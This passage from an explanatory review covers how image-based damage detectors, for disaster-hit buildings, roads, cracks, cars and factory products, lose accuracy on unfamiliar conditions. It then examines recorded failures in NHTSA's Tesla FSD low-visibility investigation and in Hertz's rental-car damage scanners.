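The surroundings also caused false alarms. MambaBDA labelled 11 of the 38 buildings on the snow-covered outskirts as damaged, though all 38 were intact. Snow had brightened the ground around the buildings between the two images. With the plug-in, false alarms fell to 2.

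One town with 72 destroyed buildings is a small sample, and the result for another earthquake could be quite different.

### Other recent tests on unseen disasters

In *Improved MambdaBDA Framework for Robust Building Damage Assessment Across Disaster Domains*, Gençoğlu and Ekenel (2026) trained MambaBDA on xBD and tested it on three disasters outside that dataset. They also tested three modifications, alone and in combination: a loss function that gives more weight to difficult cases, a component that suppresses irrelevant background, and a component that corrects small misalignments between the pre- and post-disaster images. They used the xView2 score as the overall score.

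| Test images | Finding buildings | Grading damage | Overall | Best modified version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xBD | 84.9% | 75.2% | 78.1% | 79.2% |
| Pakistan floods, 2022 | 60.3% | 16.4% | 29.6% | 56.6% |
| Hurricane Ida, 2021 | 89.0% | 20.0% | 40.7% | 46.5% |
| Türkiye earthquakes, 2023 | 84.0% | 0.02% | 25.2% | 27.1% |

As in the 2020 tests, the model often found the buildings but graded their damage badly. Its damage score for Türkiye was near zero partly because the score is a harmonic mean of the F1 for each damage level, which a single very low value pulls down. The model's F1 was 97% for intact buildings and 18% for destroyed ones, but 0% for minor damage.

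The shift to a new disaster does not explain all of this loss. A copy of MambaBDA trained on other images from the Türkiye earthquakes still scored only 48.2%, so those images are hard to assess even without the shift. They include few damaged buildings, and the before and after images are poorly aligned. A copy trained on images of the Pakistan floods reached 80.5%, so the shift matters more there.

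The gain of 27 points on the Pakistan floods is the largest in the study, but a developer could not have counted on it, because the best combination of modifications differed between disasters and nobody can know it in advance. A developer would naturally have chosen the version that did best on xBD, which gained 7.5 points on the Pakistan floods, 2.4 on Hurricane Ida and nothing on the Türkiye earthquakes.

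Dietrich and colleagues tested whether free images from the European Union's Sentinel satellites could be used for the same task. Each pixel covers about 10 by 10 metres, roughly the size of a house, so they merged all the damage levels into one. They trained each model twice, once with every test disaster represented in the training data and once with whole disasters held back. The score is again weighted 30% for finding buildings and 70% for recognising damage.

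| Model | Familiar disasters | Unseen disasters |
|---|---|---|
| Simple two-step convolutional network | 76.1% | 71.0% |
| ChangeMamba, of which MambaBDA is a variant | 80.0% | 65.5% |
| Prithvi, a foundation model for satellite images | 76.4% | 63.4% |
| DOFA, another foundation model | 72.3% | 53.3% |

The simple network performed best on unseen disasters, although ChangeMamba did better on familiar ones. Dietrich and colleagues suggest that the more complex models memorise details of particular places and events. They trained only the final layers of both foundation models, so further training might have helped. The two columns also use different test images, which may explain some of the change.

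The damage F1 varied widely between unseen disasters, from 83% for a wildfire in Santa Rosa, California, to 38.5% for Hurricane Matthew and 25% for a tsunami in the Sunda Strait. Large burnt areas are easy to see even in coarse images. After an earthquake in Mexico, the network detected no damage, even though it had trained on other images of that earthquake. The damaged buildings were small and scattered, and the damage was not visible in these images, even to human analysts.

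### Counting destroyed buildings after a hurricane and two fires

The tests so far used labels that annotators drew from images. *Neurosymbolic disaster assessment from satellite imagery* (Gupta, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared its models with independent records for individual buildings. The records for the Eaton and Palisades fires, which struck the Los Angeles area in January 2025, came from damage inspections by California's fire agency. The records for Hurricane Ian, which hit Florida in 2022, came from a "virtual" assessment rather than a ground survey.

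Their system, SIREN, finds each building in the earlier image, classifies it as destroyed or not, and counts the results with ordinary code. The researchers compared it with four foundation models, including a version of DINOv3 trained on satellite images. They had trained each model to output a count directly from a whole pair of images. None of the systems had been trained on the three disasters. The table gives the average error in the number of destroyed buildings per scene. Each scene is about 310 metres wide.

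| System | Hurricane Ian | Eaton fire | Palisades fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIREN | 3.2 | 8.0 | 1.7 |
| Best of the four foundation models | 5.7 | 12.6 | 1.8 |
| DINOv3 | 8.2 | 16.9 | 2.4 |

DINOv3 had the largest error of all five systems in each disaster. It was also the least accurate of the four foundation models at counting destroyed buildings in familiar disasters, so these errors do not show that its accuracy falls unusually far in unfamiliar ones. Its features may still be useful for damage mapping. When Guo and colleagues built their two experts on DINOv3 instead of ResNet-50, the plug-in corrected more errors on buildings that differ from their neighbours. DINOv3 may be better suited to classifying one building at a time than to counting all the buildings in a scene.

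An average error of 8 buildings could be small in a dense suburb but large in a village, and the errors alone do not show what share of the destroyed buildings SIREN got wrong. The image scale also changed, from about 0.8 metres per pixel in training to 0.3 in the new images, so a building of the same size was more than twice as many pixels wide. This may have contributed to the errors, particularly for models that estimate a count from the whole scene.

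Gupta and colleagues also asked two multimodal chat models, without training them for the task, to count buildings and roads in images from 15 other disasters. Claude Opus 5.5's error, averaged over eight kinds of question, was 32% lower than that of a program that always answers zero, while GPT-6.1 Sol's was 60% higher. SIREN's error was 54% lower than the program's, but SIREN had trained on other images of the same disasters.

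### Radar through cloud and darkness

Cloud, smoke and darkness can hide a disaster area from ordinary satellite cameras, but not from satellite radar, known as synthetic aperture radar (SAR). BRIGHT, a collection of images from 14 disasters, pairs an ordinary image from before each disaster with a SAR image from after it, so a model trained on it has to compare two very different kinds of image.

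Guo and colleagues tested five models on BRIGHT image pairs from familiar disasters, and the models found only 8–12% of the damaged buildings that stood among intact ones. The plug-in reduced false alarms in damaged neighbourhoods but did not help find these isolated buildings. A single damaged building leaves a weak signal in a radar image, and even the expert given only the building found just 12%, so the neighbourhood shortcut is not the main problem here.

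*Advancing All-Weather Building Damage Mapping to the Instance Level* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 BRIGHT Challenge, in which models had to outline every building and label it intact, damaged or destroyed. Teams competed first on hidden images from familiar disasters, then on images from two disasters the models had not seen, a 2025 wildfire in California and a 2025 hurricane in Jamaica.

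The best team in the first round had a mean average precision (mAP) of 51.3%, but scored only 6.9% on the new disasters. A different team won the second round with 18.2%. Among teams that took part in both rounds, the correlation between their two rankings was only 0.35. This is stronger evidence than the results from the two networks of 2020 that accuracy on familiar disasters poorly predicts accuracy on new ones. By contrast, Miller and colleagues found a nearly linear relationship between familiar and new accuracy for several other kinds of shift.

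Part of the drop reflects a different mix of damage classes. Most buildings in the wildfire area were destroyed, and most in the hurricane area were damaged but still standing. mAP weights the three classes equally, but the average precision for each class depends on how common that class is, so a model tuned to the usual mix does badly in both areas. "Damaged" had been the hardest class in the teams' own development tests, yet it was the easiest for the leading teams on the new disasters.

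The winning team adapted its system to each disaster. A classifier identified the type of disaster, and for a wildfire the system lowered the confidence needed to label a building destroyed. The team also used the model's most confident predictions on the new images as extra training labels. These steps, along with combining several models, raised the system's mAP from 11.0% to 18.2%. No other ranked team exceeded 10% on the wildfire. Training on a model's own predictions can reinforce its mistakes, and the challenge did not measure how often this happened.

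The second-placed team held back whole disasters during development to test its model on events it had not seen. This lowered its mAP from 26.7% to 14.8%, much closer to its final score of 18.1%.

Chen and colleagues caution that two disasters are too few for firm conclusions, and that the satellites and seasons also changed. The challenge was easier than a real emergency in one respect, because the organisers had already aligned the images. Automatic alignment of radar with ordinary images can be off by several metres, enough to place a small house on its neighbour's plot.

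Radar can work better than these results suggest. *Earthquake damage mapped more comprehensively and accurately by radar satellites* (2025) reports that radar maps of damage from the 2023 earthquakes in Türkiye were better than comparable maps made from ordinary images by either a machine-learning model or human analysts. Such radar maps compare radar images with each other, so changes in the echoes stand out more clearly than when a model compares a photograph with a radar image. That may explain why the results differ so much from those on BRIGHT.

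### Damage maps made during real emergencies

Few published studies seem to compare damage maps from real emergencies with inspections on the ground. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, researchers compared a satellite damage map with a more detailed assessment based on images from aircraft. According to *Computational Socioeconomics* (2019), the satellite map captured the pattern of damage, especially in the worst-hit areas, but did not contain enough information to measure its severity.

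Newer tools work much faster. *Situational Awareness as the Imperative Capability for Disaster Resilience* (2025) reports that SKAI, which the World Food Programme helped develop, classifies building damage within hours. Speed is not evidence of accuracy, though, and rescuers could go to the wrong streets if a map misses many buildings.

One way to avoid the loss of accuracy on unseen disasters is to label some images of the new disaster and train the model on them. Microsoft and the American Red Cross did this after a tornado hit Rolling Fork, Mississippi, in March 2023. *Rapid building damage assessment workflow* (2023) reports a precision of 86% and a recall of 80% for damaged buildings, measured against data collected after the disaster. If 100 buildings were damaged, a model with these scores would find 80 of them and wrongly flag about 13 undamaged ones. These scores are much better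 than most results on unseen disasters, but this model had trained on images of the disaster it was tested on. The test also covers only one tornado, and the method requires people to label images during the emergency.

Microsoft's AI for Good lab now uses a similar approach in a platform called HASTE, which trains a separate model for each scene. Even a model trained on the right disaster can't assess buildings hidden by cloud. *HASTE* (2026) reports that cloud hid 65,000 of 110,000 building footprints (59%) in Black River, Jamaica, and 17,000 of 61,000 (28%) in Montego Bay. The lab therefore publishes error estimates with its maps and marks such buildings as hidden or unknown, because users could otherwise easily mistake them for intact ones.

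## Damage to roads, structures, vehicles and products

Inspectors also photograph damage at close range, where a pixel may cover a millimetre instead of a metre. Clouds are no longer a problem, but shadows, water and reflections can look like damage. A wet patch darkens asphalt much as a pothole does, and a lamp reflected in a car door resembles a scratch. How often these lookalikes occur depends on the place and the lighting, so a model that has learned to ignore them in one place may not ignore them in another.

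### Roads

Some Japanese municipalities find road damage with a smartphone mounted behind a car's windscreen. In *Transfer Learning-based Road Damage Detection for Multiple Countries*, Arya, Maeda and colleagues (2020) tested whether a detector trained on Japanese photographs also works elsewhere. They trained a small detector on up to 10,000 of these photographs and tested it on 1,000 photographs from each of Japan, India and the Czech Republic. For comparison, they trained other copies on local photographs. The table gives F1 scores at an IoU threshold of 0.5. Alligator cracks are networks of cracks that look like reptile skin.

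| Training photographs | Tested in | Longitudinal cracks | Alligator cracks | Potholes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 Japanese | Japan | 30.8% | 50.4% | 40.1% |
| 10,000 Japanese | India | 5.1% | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| 2,000 Indian | India | 14.1% | 43.2% | 26.6% |
| 8,000 Indian | India | 22.6% | 44.2% | 30.7% |
| 10,000 Japanese and 8,000 Indian | India | 22.4% | 48.7% | 30.5% |

The detector trained on Japanese photographs had an F1 of about 5% or less in India, whether it had trained on 2,000 photographs or 10,000. A detector trained on 2,000 Indian photographs did far better on the same test images, so the damage was visible in them. In the Czech Republic, the Japanese detector's best F1 for any type of damage was 17.5%, compared with 28.2% for a detector trained on 2,000 local photographs.

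Differences between the roads may not explain the whole drop. The Japanese dataset labels ruts as potholes, and the Indian photographs came from a newer version of the phone app and originally had a different shape. Some damage also has no single correct label. Arya and colleagues show an Indian road where alligator cracks have merged into potholes, and a detector can be marked wrong for a label that a road engineer would accept.

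Adding 10,000 Japanese photographs to a training set of 2,000 Czech ones raised F1 for longitudinal cracks from 26.3% to 31.8% but lowered it for potholes from 19.6% to 9.2%. Potholes were rare in the Czech photographs and made up an even smaller share of the combined set.

*RDD2022* (2022) introduced a later collection of 47,420 photographs from Japan, India, the Czech Republic, Norway, the United States and China. The collection could support a much larger test of this kind, but its official competition uses the same six countries for training and testing. *Joint Training of Image Generator and Detector for Road Defect Detection* (2025) follows that procedure. In one of its experiments, *StripRFNet* (2025) randomly divides the Chinese photographs into training, validation and test sets. Neither design measures how well a detector works in a country missing from its training data.

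Few RDD2022 scores seem to come from tests that left a whole country out of training, so the evidence on new countries is weak. The 2020 experiment used a small detector that shrank every photograph to 300 by 300 pixels, and a current detector might lose less accuracy.

### Cracks in pavement and concrete

Crack detection usually means segmentation, because engineers want to know a crack's length and width. In *Deep Learning for Crack Detection*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained several networks on a large mixture of public crack photographs and tested them on two collections that were not in the mixture. DeepCrack consists of ordinary photographs, while 3DCrack consists of laser scans of roads in the US state of Georgia, in which each pixel's brightness represents the height of the surface. They then added training images from both collections and repeated the test. The table gives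 IoU.

| Network | DeepCrack, unseen | DeepCrack, after adding its images | 3DCrack, unseen | 3DCrack, after adding its images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCrack network | 38.7% | 55.7% | 18.1% | 58.4% |
| ResUNet | 44.1% | 63.3% | 27.9% | 67.0% |
| CrackSAM | 50.2% | 71.1% | 30.0% | 60.0% |

CrackSAM is an adapted version of SAM, Meta's foundation model for outlining objects. It did best of the three on both unseen collections, but its IoU was 21 points lower on DeepCrack and 30 points lower on 3DCrack than after training on images from those collections. The gap on 3DCrack includes the effect of switching from camera to laser images.

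On 3DCrack, the networks lost accuracy by marking undamaged pavement as cracked. With the local images, CrackSAM's precision rose from 32% to 70%, while its recall fell from 76% to 74%. Zhang and colleagues found that CrackSAM tended to draw cracks too wide and sometimes marked other details of the pavement. ResUNet readily marked surface texture, road markings and shadows as cracks.

Thin cracks make these scores very sensitive to small errors. Suppose a straight crack is w pixels wide and a model marks it with the right width but one pixel too far to the side. Then

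IoU = (w − 1) / (w + 1)

If a model draws a crack at the right width but one pixel to the side, the IoU is 82% for a crack 10 pixels wide, 50% for one 3 pixels wide and zero for one a single pixel wide. If the model instead marks one extra pixel on each side, the IoU is w/(w + 2), where w is the crack's width in pixels, or 33% for a crack one pixel wide. Each pixel in 3DCrack covers 4 millimetres, so many cracks there are only a pixel or two across. CrackSAM's 30% could therefore include many cracks that it found in the right place but drew too wide. Two human annotators who disagree by one pixel about the edge of a hairline crack will also have a low IoU with each other.

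Moving the camera further away has a similar effect. A crack 1.5 millimetres wide covers three pixels at a resolution of half a millimetre per pixel, but less than half a pixel at the resolution of 3DCrack. Photographing one 1.5-millimetre crack from eleven distances, as *Inspect Any Crack* (2026) describes, is a good way to isolate this effect. A drop in accuracy between two crack collections may be due to differences in resolution and labelling habits as much as differences in the concrete or the light.

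A fairly small number of local labels can recover much of the loss. When Zhang and colleagues trained CrackSAM on a quarter of the 3DCrack training images, about 285, it reached an IoU of 56.4%. Adding data from elsewhere did not always help. ResUNet scored 72.5% on DeepCrack after training on that collection alone, but 63.3% after training on the large mixture that included it.

Another remedy is to tune less of the network. *Segment Any Crack* (2025) reports that tuning only the normalisation parameters, which rescale the network's internal values, improved results on three unseen collections of road, façade and concrete images.

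### Dents and scratches on vehicles

A shallow dent in a car door usually has the same colour as the paint around it, so it shows up in a photograph mainly because it bends reflections and changes the shading. If the dent tilts the surface by 1 degree, it turns the reflected light by 2 degrees, so the reflection of something 3 metres away shifts by about 10 centimetres. For the same dent, this shift is easy to see in a photograph where the door reflects a sharp edge, such as a row of lamps, but almost impossible to see in one where it reflects an evenly grey sky.

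The best-known public collection of car damage, from *CarDD* (2022), has 4,000 photographs with over 9,000 labelled dents, scratches, cracks, shattered windows, broken lamps and flat tyres. Researchers typically train on one part of it and test on another. *C-DiffDet+* (2025), for example, uses a test set with 307 scratches but only 70 cracks, and describes the two as hard to tell apart. Few public collections include minor dents, so *Small Dents, Big Impact* (2025) adds a collection of them, photographed from different angles and in different light.

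None of these three works measures how far accuracy falls on photographs from another source, so the size of the drop for vehicles is unknown. They also don't test commercial scanners, such as those Hertz uses on rental cars. A scanner with its own lamps may do much better than a model for phone photographs, or may have problems that such photographs don't reveal. Finding out would require testing the scanner itself on cars that independent inspectors have also examined.

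### Products in a factory

In a factory, defects are rare and nobody can list all of them in advance. Many inspection systems therefore learn only from photographs of intact products and flag whatever looks different. A common design works as follows:

1. A pretrained network computes features for every small patch of the training photographs, and a program stores a selection of them.
2. For each patch of a new photograph, the program measures the distance to the most similar stored features.
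3. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the program marks the patch as defective.

An inspection system can mistake unfamiliar lighting for a defect. In an example from *MATCH* (2026), a model flagged an object because of lighting that never occurred in training. Factories can control their lighting, but Heckler-Kram, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Reality*, point out that lamps age, stray light gets in, and the camera's angle or focus can change.

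*The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test for changed lighting, with more than 8,000 images of eight kinds of product, including cans, fabric, rice and glass vials. The training images and one hidden test set have regular lighting. Another hidden test set shows the same scenes under lighting drawn at random from four to six conditions. Because the objects and defects are the same, any difference between scores on the two test sets comes from the light. The table gives F1 for defective pixels, combining results from a 2025 competition with those of a later method in *SuperADD* (Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues, 2026).

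| Method | Regular lighting | Mixed lighting | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSFlow | 21.8% | 9.0% | 59% |
| EfficientAD | 15.4% | 8.0% | 48% |
| PatchCore | 3.7% | 3.4% | 8% |
| ISVL, winner in 2025 | 53.8% | 51.4% | 4% |
| SuperADD, 2026 | 57.4% | 54.4% | 5% |

The mixed set includes some images with regular lighting, so the drop under new lighting alone is probably somewhat larger.

PatchCore's small drop in F1 is misleading because its score was already close to zero. F1 depends on a single threshold, whereas AU-PRO measures how much of each defect a method covers, averaged over all thresholds at which it wrongly marks at most 5% of intact pixels. *Reproducing INP-Former* (Liang and Osorio Rivera, 2026) quotes published AU-PRO scores for larger input images, which fell from 41.9% to 35.8% for PatchCore and from 40.0% to 25.3% for EfficientAD. PatchCore could therefore locate many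 defects, but its threshold was badly set.

The 2025 competitors relied heavily on data augmentation, such as simulated changes in lighting. SuperADD multiplies the pixel values of its training images by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2, and uses DINOv3 to compute features. Its average F1 combines very different results for different products. F1 fell from 88.5% to 86.1% for fabric, from 26.4% to 18.4% for wall plugs, and from 11.6% to 0.4% for cans, which are made of reflective metal. SuperADD also often missed very thin scratches on metal.

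Underexposure seems to reduce accuracy more than overexposure. Liang and Osorio Rivera tested INP-Former, which reconstructs each image as if the product were intact and flags the areas where the reconstruction fails. Its AU-PRO fell from 32.8% to 28.1% on underexposed images but was 33.3% on overexposed ones. They had only 4 to 12 intact images per product and lighting condition, so small differences may be due to chance.

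INP-Former's AUROC, the chance that it gives a defective product a higher score than an intact one, was 99.7% on MVTec AD and 63.4% on its successor, MVTec AD 2. Under regular lighting alone, it was 68.2% on MVTec AD 2, so most of the drop comes from harder products and smaller defects rather than changes in lighting.

Digitally altered images can also be a poor guide to the effect of real changes. In *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025), four methods lost 2 to 7 points of AUROC after real changes in background, lighting or camera angle. They lost 17 to 42 points on images of other products with computer-added noise, blur and similar alterations.

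### Updating the picture of an intact product

Real changes to a camera set-up can cause much larger losses. In *Renormaly*, Cao, Nghiem and colleagues (2026) used RobustAD, a collection of photographs of real objects taken under changed conditions, to test detectors built on four pretrained networks. In the set-ups where a detector lost at least 5 points of AUROC, the average loss was 20 points with DINOv3 and 40 to 45 points with the other three networks.

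They then left the networks unchanged and rebuilt only the stored set of intact features, using 16 photographs of intact products from the new set-up. This typically recovered 93% to 99% of the loss. They had also added 16 photographs to the original reference set, so the larger number of images does not explain the gain.

Suppose intact patches usually lie at a distance of 1 from the stored features, defects lie at 2, and the system flags anything above 1.5. A new lamp adds 0.8 to every distance. Intact patches are now at 1.8, so the system flags every product, although defects still stand out at 2.8. Storing features photographed under the new lamp brings the distances back down. This fails if the change has hidden the defect, for instance if the new lamp no longer casts a shadow in a scratch.

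A factory can easily photograph 16 intact products after replacing a lamp. Road damage detectors learn from examples of damage, so, going by the results above, a road authority would need hundreds or thousands of labelled local photographs.

Fixed lighting seems to help, but these scores don't isolate its effect. The best factory methods lost about 5% of their F1 when only the light changed, while the Japanese road detector's F1 for alligator cracks was 94% lower in India than in Japan. The roads, the camera software and possibly the labelling also differed between the two countries. The drop in a scanner tunnel for cars is probably between these two, since its lamps stay the same but the cars arrive wet or dirty and in many colours.

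## Failures recorded in deployed systems

Once a system is in use, crash reports, complaints and official investigations can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. These records sometimes show how a failure happened, but they cannot show how often such failures happen, because people seldom file a report when a system works.

A file of failures doesn't show how often a system fails unless it also records how often the system was used. Nine failures in fog would be a failure rate of about 1% if the system made 1,000 foggy trips, but about one in 110,000 if it made a million. The file would also be a biased sample, because some failures are easier to notice than others. A renter billed for a dent that doesn't exist will probably complain, but one whose real dent the scanner missed will not.

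Causes are also hard to establish. Researchers in a laboratory can change only the light, but in a real incident the light, the place, the software and the people using it may all have contributed. Often only the company has the images.

### Tesla crashes in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. It relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it introduced a "degradation detection system", software meant to detect when the cameras' visibility is too poor and warn the driver.

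In October 2024 the US road safety agency NHTSA opened an investigation, PE24031, into four crashes in which a Tesla using Full Self-Driving (FSD) had entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one crash the car killed a pedestrian, and another involved a reported injury, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). On March 18, 2026, the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. By then it had identified nine crashes, one fatal and one with an injury. The investigation now covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles with FSD, up from 2.4 million, partly because it includes newer model years.

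NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes the agency reviewed during the first stage of its investigation, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD gave no warning or warned too late. In each of these additional crashes, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

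These are preliminary findings. NHTSA wrote that the data "raise concerns", and it had not concluded that the cars have a safety defect.

FSD may have failed in two ways in these crashes, by missing the vehicle and by not detecting that its view was poor. Dust can hide a car so completely that no software could find it in the image. But the image may still clearly show that something is blocking the view, in which case the software could have warned the driver. Failing to warn can therefore be a recognition failure even when the car was impossible to detect. It is unclear from NHTSA's summaries whether the missed vehicles were visible in the camera images. The agency has asked Tesla for video of the crashes, which could help answer this.

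### Tesla's update

The fatal crash happened on November 28, 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on June 27, 2024, and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if it had been installed at the time. Tesla did not identify a likely effect in the other six.

When NHTSA opened the engineering analysis, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. Its concerns cover both the original and updated systems. It also planned to examine six more recent incidents that might be related.

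Tesla said in April 2025 that its "direct photon counting" eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare. If this means the network uses the sensor's readings before the usual processing, it could preserve detail that the processing discards, but it could not recover detail from pixels that had reached their maximum charge.

### What NHTSA asked Tesla in July 2026

On July 2, 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The agency asked for the greatest distance at which the system can detect an object, and the greatest at which it can classify one, in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. If Tesla has no such measurements, it must supply comparable test data or explain how it expects performance to differ from clear conditions.

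As in the track tests, detection distance determines whether a car can stop in time. With the same braking, a car at 100 km/h needs about 43 metres to stop, so FSD could stop for a stationary car it detects in fog at 60 metres. If FSD instead only warns the driver at 60 metres, and the driver takes 1.5 seconds to brake, the car travels 42 metres before braking and hits the stationary car at about 76 km/h. A warning about poor visibility therefore has to come well before the system detects the obstacle, which is why NHTSA also asked how long the system takes to recognise fog or glare and alert the driver.

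The agency wants to know why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A driver may overlook a silent yellow message, and that would be a fault in the warning's design rather than in image recognition.

NHTSA asked about two versions of the software that detects poor visibility, requesting each one's confusion matrix, warning threshold, and number of training and test images that show fog, glare or dust. It also asked what Tesla has done since April 2023 to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes caused the system to miss more real cases. As a hypothetical example of how that could happen, suppose the cameras are badly impaired in 100 of 100,000 minutes of driving. With a low warning threshold, the software catches 95 of those minutes but raises 1,000 false alarms. Raising the threshold cuts the false alarms to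 50, but the software then catches only 60 of the impaired minutes. Drivers would probably find the higher threshold less annoying, but they would get no warning in 40 impaired minutes instead of 5.

NHTSA also listed 15 public statements and videos by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asked whether they match what the system can do. In one, Musk wrote that FSD "can operate in all conditions", replying to someone who had posted that it struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. A driver who believes Musk's claim may be slower to take over.

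One request in the letter concerns an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The letter does not describe the document's contents, and the title alone is not evidence that radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes. The drives through fog in northern Europe, described earlier, are better evidence that additional sensors can help.

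Tesla had until August 12, 2026, to respond. An engineering analysis is the last step before NHTSA closes a case or pushes for a recall, according to Electrek (2026). The investigation still seems to be open. The most recent account, *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* by the Chinese car column 试驾备忘录 (2026), describes it as unresolved on December 5. It also reports that in November 2026 Tesla changed how FSD controls its speed in bad weather. The column labels the article as AI-generated, so it is weak evidence.

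Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, report further deaths in crashes where FSD or Tesla's older Autopilot was reportedly in use. These should not be added to the nine visibility crashes, because the use of either system does not by itself show that poor visibility was a factor.

### What the crash count leaves out

Companies reported seven of the nine crashes to NHTSA under its Standing General Order, which covers certain crashes involving automated driving. For systems like FSD, where the driver remains responsible, the current order requires a report only if the system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, struck a pedestrian or cyclist, or set off an airbag. It therefore usually doesn't cover minor collisions, such as a Tesla denting another car in fog.

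Some crashes that do qualify may also be missing. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, a manufacturer may not know about a crash unless the owner reports it, although cars that transmit data can alert the company automatically. A company with good data may therefore report more crashes than a competitor even if its cars are at least as safe. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. The agency's file for the engineering analysis lists no complaints from vehicle owners (NHTSA), so the analysis depends heavily on company reports.

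Crash counts also depend on the definition used. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) covered crashes in which FSD was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. In 2026 the agency shortened this to 15 seconds. A crash 20 seconds after the driver switched FSD off would count under the first definition but not the second.

In both letters, reduced visibility means conditions that the car cannot clear, whereas headlights may clear darkness and wipers may clear ordinary rain. The nine crashes are therefore not a count of all FSD crashes in difficult light or weather. Night driving, which caused the largest accuracy losses in the tests on real street images, is mostly outside the investigation.

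The most important missing figure is the distance driven on FSD in glare, fog and dust. NHTSA has twice asked Tesla for monthly mileage by driving mode, but not by visibility, so even a complete answer would not let the agency calculate a crash rate for these conditions. To judge whether FSD is more dangerous than a human driver, the agency would also need the human crash rate in the same conditions. A simple comparison could still be misleading, because drivers may switch FSD off in the thickest fog.

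Manufacturers have figures on fleet size and mileage, but the order does not require them to report these. The insurance institute IIHS has urged NHTSA to require standardised reporting of automated vehicles' mileage. This seems practical, because MITRE (2025), a US research organisation, used mileage data from several manufacturers to estimate how well driver assistance systems work. For visibility crashes, companies would also have to record the weather or the state of the cameras.

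### Hertz and the rental car scanners

Hertz began installing drive-through scanners made by UVeye in autumn 2024 to inspect its rental cars. Cameras photograph the car before and after the rental, and software compares the images to find new damage. Employees previously walked around each car with a clipboard or tablet, which took 7 to 20 minutes, according to Vision Systems Design's *From Clipboards to Cameras* (2025).

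In summer 2025, renters began to complain publicly about charges for marks they could hardly see. Kelly Rogers, who had returned a minivan in Atlanta, said the supposed dent "could have been a shadow", but Hertz reviewed the case and said the dent was new (The Star's *AI is making sure you pay for that ding* (2025)). Lindsay Owens, a consumer advocate, told CBS News that other customers had disputed charges because they thought the scanner had flagged a shadow.

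A scanner could plausibly mistake a shadow for a dent, since a shallow dent shows up mainly through shading and reflections. But these are allegations, and the published accounts include no independent inspection that confirmed one. An inspector could easily check while the car is still available by moving a lamp, since a shadow would move or disappear, unlike a dent.

Several different faults could lead to the same complaint:

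- The scanner mistakes a shadow, reflection or patch of dirt for damage.
- It finds a real dent that was already there but that the first scan missed, for instance because the car was wet.
- It correctly finds a new mark that is too small to justify a charge.
- Hertz adds high fees or makes the charge hard to dispute.

Only the first two are recognition errors. The third depends on where the company sets its threshold, and UVeye says it calibrates its scanners to detect different levels of damage for different clients. The fourth is unrelated to the images.

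Many of the complaints concern the last two. Adam Foley, another renter, received a bill totaling $350 for two small dents that he had not noticed. Hertz later waived the charges, but that doesn't establish that the dents were imaginary. Senator Richard Blumenthal's letter to Hertz's chief executive (Blumenthal, 2025) described a renter billed $195, $80 for the repair and $115 in fees, for a dent that neither the renter nor a Hertz employee had seen. This is probably Rogers's case, because the letter cites the New York Times article in which she appears. Another renter, charged $440 for a scuff, was told to expect a reply within ten business days, although Hertz's discount offer expired after seven days.

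### What Hertz's figures show

Hertz said it had scanned more than 675,000 rentals and over 97% showed no billable damage, according to CBS News' *Behind the controversial AI tech used to inspect rental vehicles for damages*. The scans therefore led to a finding of billable damage in fewer than 3% of those rentals, or about 20,000. These figures do not show how many of the findings were correct.

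Two invented cases fit the figure equally well. In both, the scanner finds all the real damage.

| | Few errors | Many errors |
|---|---|---|
| Rentals with new damage | 19,575 | 13,500 |
| Undamaged cars wrongly flagged | 0.1%, or 655 | 1%, or 6,615 |
| Total flagged | 20,230 | 20,115 |
| Share of flagged cars that are undamaged | 3% | 33% |

In both cases, about 97% of rentals have no billable damage. With so few damaged cars, a scanner that correctly clears 99% of undamaged ones could still be wrong about one in three of the cars it flags.

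UVeye advertises that its scanners detect five times as much damage as manual checks. This figure doesn't measure accuracy, because a scanner could reach it by finding dents that people overlook, by flagging shadows as damage, or both.

Senator Blumenthal asked for the accuracy rates of the scanners and of Hertz's employees, the number of appeals, and the number of claims in which an employee had seen no damage. Representative Nancy Mace, who chaired a House subcommittee on technology, also wrote to Hertz in August 2025. According to Carscoops, the House inquiry included a question about how often Hertz upholds disputed charges. Neither Hertz nor UVeye appears to have published an error rate or the outcome of disputes.

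Mace's main concern was the lack of human review. She wrote that Hertz was "apparently" the only US rental company to send customers damage assessments without such review (House Oversight Committee's *Mace Investigates Use of Artificial Intelligence for Car Rental Damage Assessments* (2025)). Her statement relied on media reports and is not a committee finding. Hertz reviewed Rogers's charge after she complained, so that review doesn't contradict Mace's statement.

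In response to the criticism, Hertz said that manual inspections had been "subjective and inconsistent" and that the scanners make the process more precise and objective. UVeye said that the scanners provide a reliable record of a car's condition. Manual inspections may well have been worse, but to test that, an employee and a scanner would have to inspect the same cars independently, and someone would then have to carefully check every car on which they disagreed and a sample of the rest.

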